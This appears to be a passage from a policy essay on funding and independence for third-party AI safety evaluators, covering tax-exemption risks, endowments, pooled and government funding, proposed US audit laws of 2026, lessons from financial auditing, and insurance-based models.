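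The usual process for revoking tax-exempt status gives a charity some protection. The IRS has to examine the charity first, and the charity can then appeal and go to court, according to Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026). Federal law also makes it a crime for senior executive officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Doggett and Sewell (2026), two Democratic members of the House, reminded the head of the IRS that he had told Congress he was committed "100 percent" to avoiding politically targeted revocations.

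The government may soon have a faster way to suspend a nonprofit's tax exemption. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties* reported in November 2026 that officials had spent months on an order that would use section 501(p) of the tax code to designate some nonprofits as having terrorist ties and immediately suspend their exemptions. No president has used the provision this way, and Trump may never sign the order. Ten days after that report, Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quoted a New York Times report of at least four criminal investigations. The memo behind the Times report didn't identify the groups.

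The IRS does not appear to have revoked, or publicly threatened to revoke, any AI safety lab's tax exemption. The closest cases involve nonprofits that oppose data centres. Jason Smith, who chairs the House committee on taxation, wants the Treasury to strip the exemptions of nonprofits that he says use Chinese money to organise protests against data centres. A Treasury spokesperson responded that tax-exempt status "is not a shield for foreign influence", according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. In September 2026 two House committees asked the IRS to investigate such groups.

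Other inquiries have dealt more closely with AI policy but have not directly threatened an exemption. In July 2026, Rep. Gooden asked the Justice Department to check whether groups that campaign on AI disclose money linked to hostile governments (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, which works on AI policy, over its use of federal grants, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

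AI safety groups have reason to expect more attention. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes repeated attacks on effective altruism by Pentagon officials in September 2026, and the movement's donors have funded much of the AI safety field. A lab that lost its tax exemption could still do research, but its donors would lose their deductions and many foundations would hesitate to fund it.

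Congress has also used the ordinary rules against a critic of Trump. In June 2026 the House Oversight Committee accused the State Democracy Defenders Fund of lobbying more than a charity may. A lab that has chosen the expenditure test and kept records of its lobbying can answer such an accusation by showing how much it spent. Under the "substantial part" test, it would have to argue about how much lobbying is too much, with officials who may have already made up their minds.

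## Other ways to pay for independent AI research

An evaluator, whether a charity or a company, can lose its income after an unwelcome report. Several other funding methods would make that less likely, but each would make the evaluator depend on someone new.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the recipient | Who can stop the money | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small donors | The public | Each donor | Nobody alone | Publicity |
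| Long unrestricted grant | One funder | The funder | Nobody until it ends | The renewal decision |
| Diversified endowment | Donors, once | The donors | Nobody | Investment markets |
| Pooled fund | Many donors | The fund's managers | The managers | The managers and their largest donors |
| Government contract | Taxpayers | An agency | The agency, or politicians who control its budget | The party in power |
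| Compulsory industry fee | AI developers | A third party | The third party, or legislators who repeal the fee | Whoever appoints the third party |

### Gifts that donors can't easily withdraw

A lab that spends $20 million a year would need 200,000 donors giving $100 each, or 20,000 giving $1,000. No single donor could put pressure on it, but donors motivated by fear of AI might stop giving at the same time if it published several reassuring reports. Mass fundraising therefore suits campaign groups better than labs that evaluate AI.

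A long grant protects a lab if the funder pays in advance or makes a binding promise. The funder could reduce the pressure of renewal by deciding each year whether to add another year to the end of a five-year grant. If it stopped extending the grant after an unwelcome report, the lab would still have four years of funding, or $80 million, and time to find another funder.

An endowment gives the most protection. The sum required is the annual budget divided by the share of the endowment that the lab spends each year:

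$20 million / 0.04 = $500 million.

That is roughly what all the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* together gave to AI safety in 2025. If the lab spent 5 per cent a year, it would need only $400 million, but the endowment would be more likely to shrink. The lab would also have to sell any donated AI shares so that its budget didn't depend on their price. With few other donors, it would probably become a private foundation, since investment income doesn't count as public support.

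The bigger difficulty is that an AI lab's costs can rise much faster than ordinary prices. Suppose the investments return 7 per cent a year and the lab spends 4 per cent of them, so its budget grows by 3 per cent a year. If the cost of researchers and computing grows by 10 per cent a year, the budget after ten years will be $26.9 million, but it will buy only what $10.4 million buys today.

Even with no investment return, $500 million could pay for two and a half such labs for ten years. A donor who expects the next decade to be the most dangerous should therefore prefer making long grants over funding an endowment. Long grants also let the donor stop funding a lab if its work becomes poor, which nobody can easily do once the lab has its own endowment.

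Pooled funds are cheaper to set up and can start at once. The protection they give depends on where their money comes from, because a fund that gets 80 per cent of it from one person isn't really pooled. Managers could cap each donor's share and publish the largest share. They could also serve fixed terms, so that a donor who disliked a grant couldn't easily get them replaced.

### Government money and its critics

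Some proposals would have governments pay for scrutiny of AI. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reports that respondents to its consultation worried companies could "capture" the auditors they hire. The agency favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). In a framework for AI laws, Anthropic (2026) goes further, suggesting that a government agency could eventually supplement or even replace independent evaluators.

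Critics object that government money brings political dependence. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) points out that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. The article comes from the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it regards as online censorship. The group argues that a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts is using such ties to gain power over AI, and so over what people can read. The article is also partisan, and a link to RAND doesn't show that any official influenced a METR assessment.

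Pressure from officials on evaluators is probably a more serious danger than evaluators exploiting officials. Curi reported in September 2026 that the White House favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself, and that some White House officials thought existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies. An evaluator that relied on the White House for contracts might hesitate to publish evidence that self-policing had failed.

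A contract with a government agency can guarantee an evaluator's right to publish, but the agency may still decline to renew it. Working for several governments protects the evaluator more. If the United States, Britain and the European Union each supplied a third of its income, one hostile government could do serious damage but probably couldn't force it to close.

### A common fund for AI developers' money

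Some reformers want AI developers to pay for evaluations, because they can best afford to, but not to choose who receives the money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) follows a German model. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

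Their plan for AI would work like this:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, brings its founding members together and supplies the first money.
2. Each company contributes a sum linked to its investment in general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 per cent of its capital spending. Philanthropists can add to the fund.
3. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This helps with antitrust law, which can cause trouble for competitors that pool resources.
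4. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor, based on experience in red-teaming and good internal security, and approves a set of evaluation methods.
5. The fund chooses and pays the assessor for each company.
6. The company provides secure access to its models. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.
7. After a set period, the assessor has to stop working with that company and somebody else takes over.

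Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each top company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. Spending has grown quickly since. If all of the $380 billion that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI in 2025 counted as capital spending, the four would together owe $190 million a year, nearly half of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety that year. A fee based on total AI spending would be fairer, because under a fee based on capital spending, a company that rents its computers would pay less than one that builds its own data centres.

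The fund gives a company much less power over its assessor. If Meta disliked a report, it could stop contributing, but every assessor would share the loss, not just the critic. Meta could still do a lot of harm by leaving, because contributions are voluntary. If four companies contributed equally, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. The managers would also know that all their contributors would prefer gentle assessors. Making the fee compulsory would remove the threat to leave, and a reserve covering a year or two of spending would help in the meantime.

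Rotating assessors has a drawback too, since each new team has to learn how the company works. Rotating them every few years is probably a reasonable compromise.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar separation with the government in charge. The government would create a clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms. Auditors would need formal accreditation, with minimum standards. AI developers that opted in would pay fees to support accredited auditors, including newcomers. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit.

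Neutral assignment is the most valuable part because when developers choose their own auditors, an auditor can win business by being lenient, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be randomly assigned to developers, especially when the stakes are high. Both schemes need several qualified evaluators for each kind of risk. If only one group can test for biological weapons, neither the clearinghouse nor the developer has a real choice.

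Letting developers opt in is the weakest part of the proposal. Suppose a good report is worth *B* to a developer, a bad one costs it *L*, and the fee is *F*. If the developer thinks it has a probability *p* of getting a good report, it gains by joining only when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *F*, which is the same as

*p* > (*F* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would gain $50 million from a good report (*B*), lose $200 million from a bad one (*L*) and pay a $10 million fee (*F*). It should join only if it is more than 84 per cent sure of a good report, so the companies that most need an audit would stay out. This would change if customers or insurers expected a report, because staying out would then also harm the company. A compulsory fee would be more reliable, but it would need a law that the industry might oppose.

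The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that partisan influence on federal agencies is growing. It blames recent Supreme Court decisions for making agencies less independent. To address this, the memo proposes that private auditors do the technical work under government supervision. That protects individual audits better than the system as a whole, since whoever controls the clearinghouse can still decide which auditors to accredit.

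### Who would pay under the US proposals of 2026

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the American proposals, which include state and federal legislation, executive action and industry plans. Several would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI developers under a government licence. As LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out, developers would typically select and pay these organisations. The same is true of most of the other proposals.

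| Proposal | Status | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; six companies signed | Developer | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Federal bill | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Connecticut pilot | State law; voluntary | Developer, from up to five approved organisations | Developer |
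| New York bill | In committee when introduced | Developer; only accredited verifiers from 2029 | Developer |
| OpenAI's plan | Industry proposal | Developer | Presumably the developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Industry proposal | Developer, with random assignment possible in high-stakes cases | Government or a pooled fund |
| Federal clearinghouse | Think-tank proposal | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in |

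The White House accord will produce results soonest. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped design its safety controls and ask it to judge them. (Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap.)

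Illinois passed the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex (2026). The audits are annual. California law gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for designating verification organisations, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version of the law would have let the state charge these organisations fees, but only to cover its own costs. A companion law bars unregistered auditors from the market, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

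The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would set strict rules for verification but leave the developer to pay for it. A large developer would hire a verifier every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The verifier would see unredacted documents, judge whether the public redactions were lawful and look for public statements that contradicted its findings. It would have to publish a summary within 60 days. The developer could not make payment depend on the results.

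That last rule would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but with yearly contracts the developer could still easily hire a different verifier after a bad one. The bill's explicit ban on financial stakes between developer and verifier applies only until 2029. After that, the state's accreditation rules would have to deal with such conflicts, and they could also bar a verifier's staff from joining a developer for a time.

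The penalties also look small. A developer that failed to comply could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a proper assessment costs close to the $10 million to $50 million that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind, paying the fine could be cheaper, though the publicity would be bad.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that, of the leading proposals, OpenAI's does the least to separate developers from their testers, because each developer would hire its own auditor. Fathom campaigns for licensed verification organisations, but licensing alone doesn't make them independent if developers still choose and pay them. It does give them something to lose, because the government can revoke their licences.

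A single testing body for the whole industry would end the competition among testers to be lenient, because no developer could switch to a friendlier one. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed such a body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded largely by their fees. But if the developers controlled the board of such a body, they could weaken its standards together.

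Changing who pays does not guarantee that an audit covers the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change how employers behaved.

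### Lessons from financial auditing

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for generations, so auditing is the best-tested example of organizations paying for their own scrutiny. Defenders of this arrangement argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition argues that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in the early 2000s.

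The same case shows the limits of reputation. Andersen was earning millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud, according to Koivula and Tlaie. It did so even though it had far more to lose than any AI evaluator does. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on auditing has found that such incentives bias results in management's favour.

Governments responded with rules but still let companies pay their own auditors. In the US, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and had independent directors hire the auditor instead of executives. Britain requires listed companies to change auditors after a set period.

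AI developers could copy some of this without waiting for a law. Under the White House accord, signatories aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. That committee could also choose the auditor and set its fee. A ban on consulting would also be simple, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators are already a step toward one.

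Other features of auditing are harder to copy. Accountants work from detailed, agreed rules, while AI evaluators are still arguing about what their tests measure. A large accounting firm has hundreds of clients and can afford to lose one, but an evaluator of frontier models may have five. Bankruptcies also tend to expose bad audits, but a flaw that an AI evaluator missed might stay hidden for years.

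Some theorists of financial regulation want auditors to be liable for their clients' false accounts even if the auditors weren't at fault. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) argues that this strict liability would not work for AI assessors. A small evaluator, for example, could never pay for a catastrophe it had failed to predict. The paper instead recommends general disclosure of testing methods and a short certificate or score for each case.

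### Insurers as paymasters

LawAI proposes making AI developers buy liability insurance, because insurers can pay for a catastrophe, up to a point. An insurer that misjudged a developer's risk would lose its own money, so it would want an accurate assessment even if the developer wanted a flattering one. The developer would still pay through its premiums and might look for an insurer that asked few questions, but a careless insurer would eventually have to pay for the accidents it failed to foresee.

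*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers. They would fund it, and it would enforce standards, have companies review each other's incidents and pool safety research. This is close to what the German boiler owners did. Each company would have a reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents. But the insurer would belong to the industry it was meant to check.

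Insurance works worst for the largest risks. An insurer with $10 billion loses everything whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care which. Koivula and Tlaie, who also want insurers to reward companies for independent assessments, accept that the global scale of AI risk makes this difficult. Insurers might pay for good research on ordinary accidents but have little reason to fund research on the catastrophes that many AI safety labs exist to prevent.
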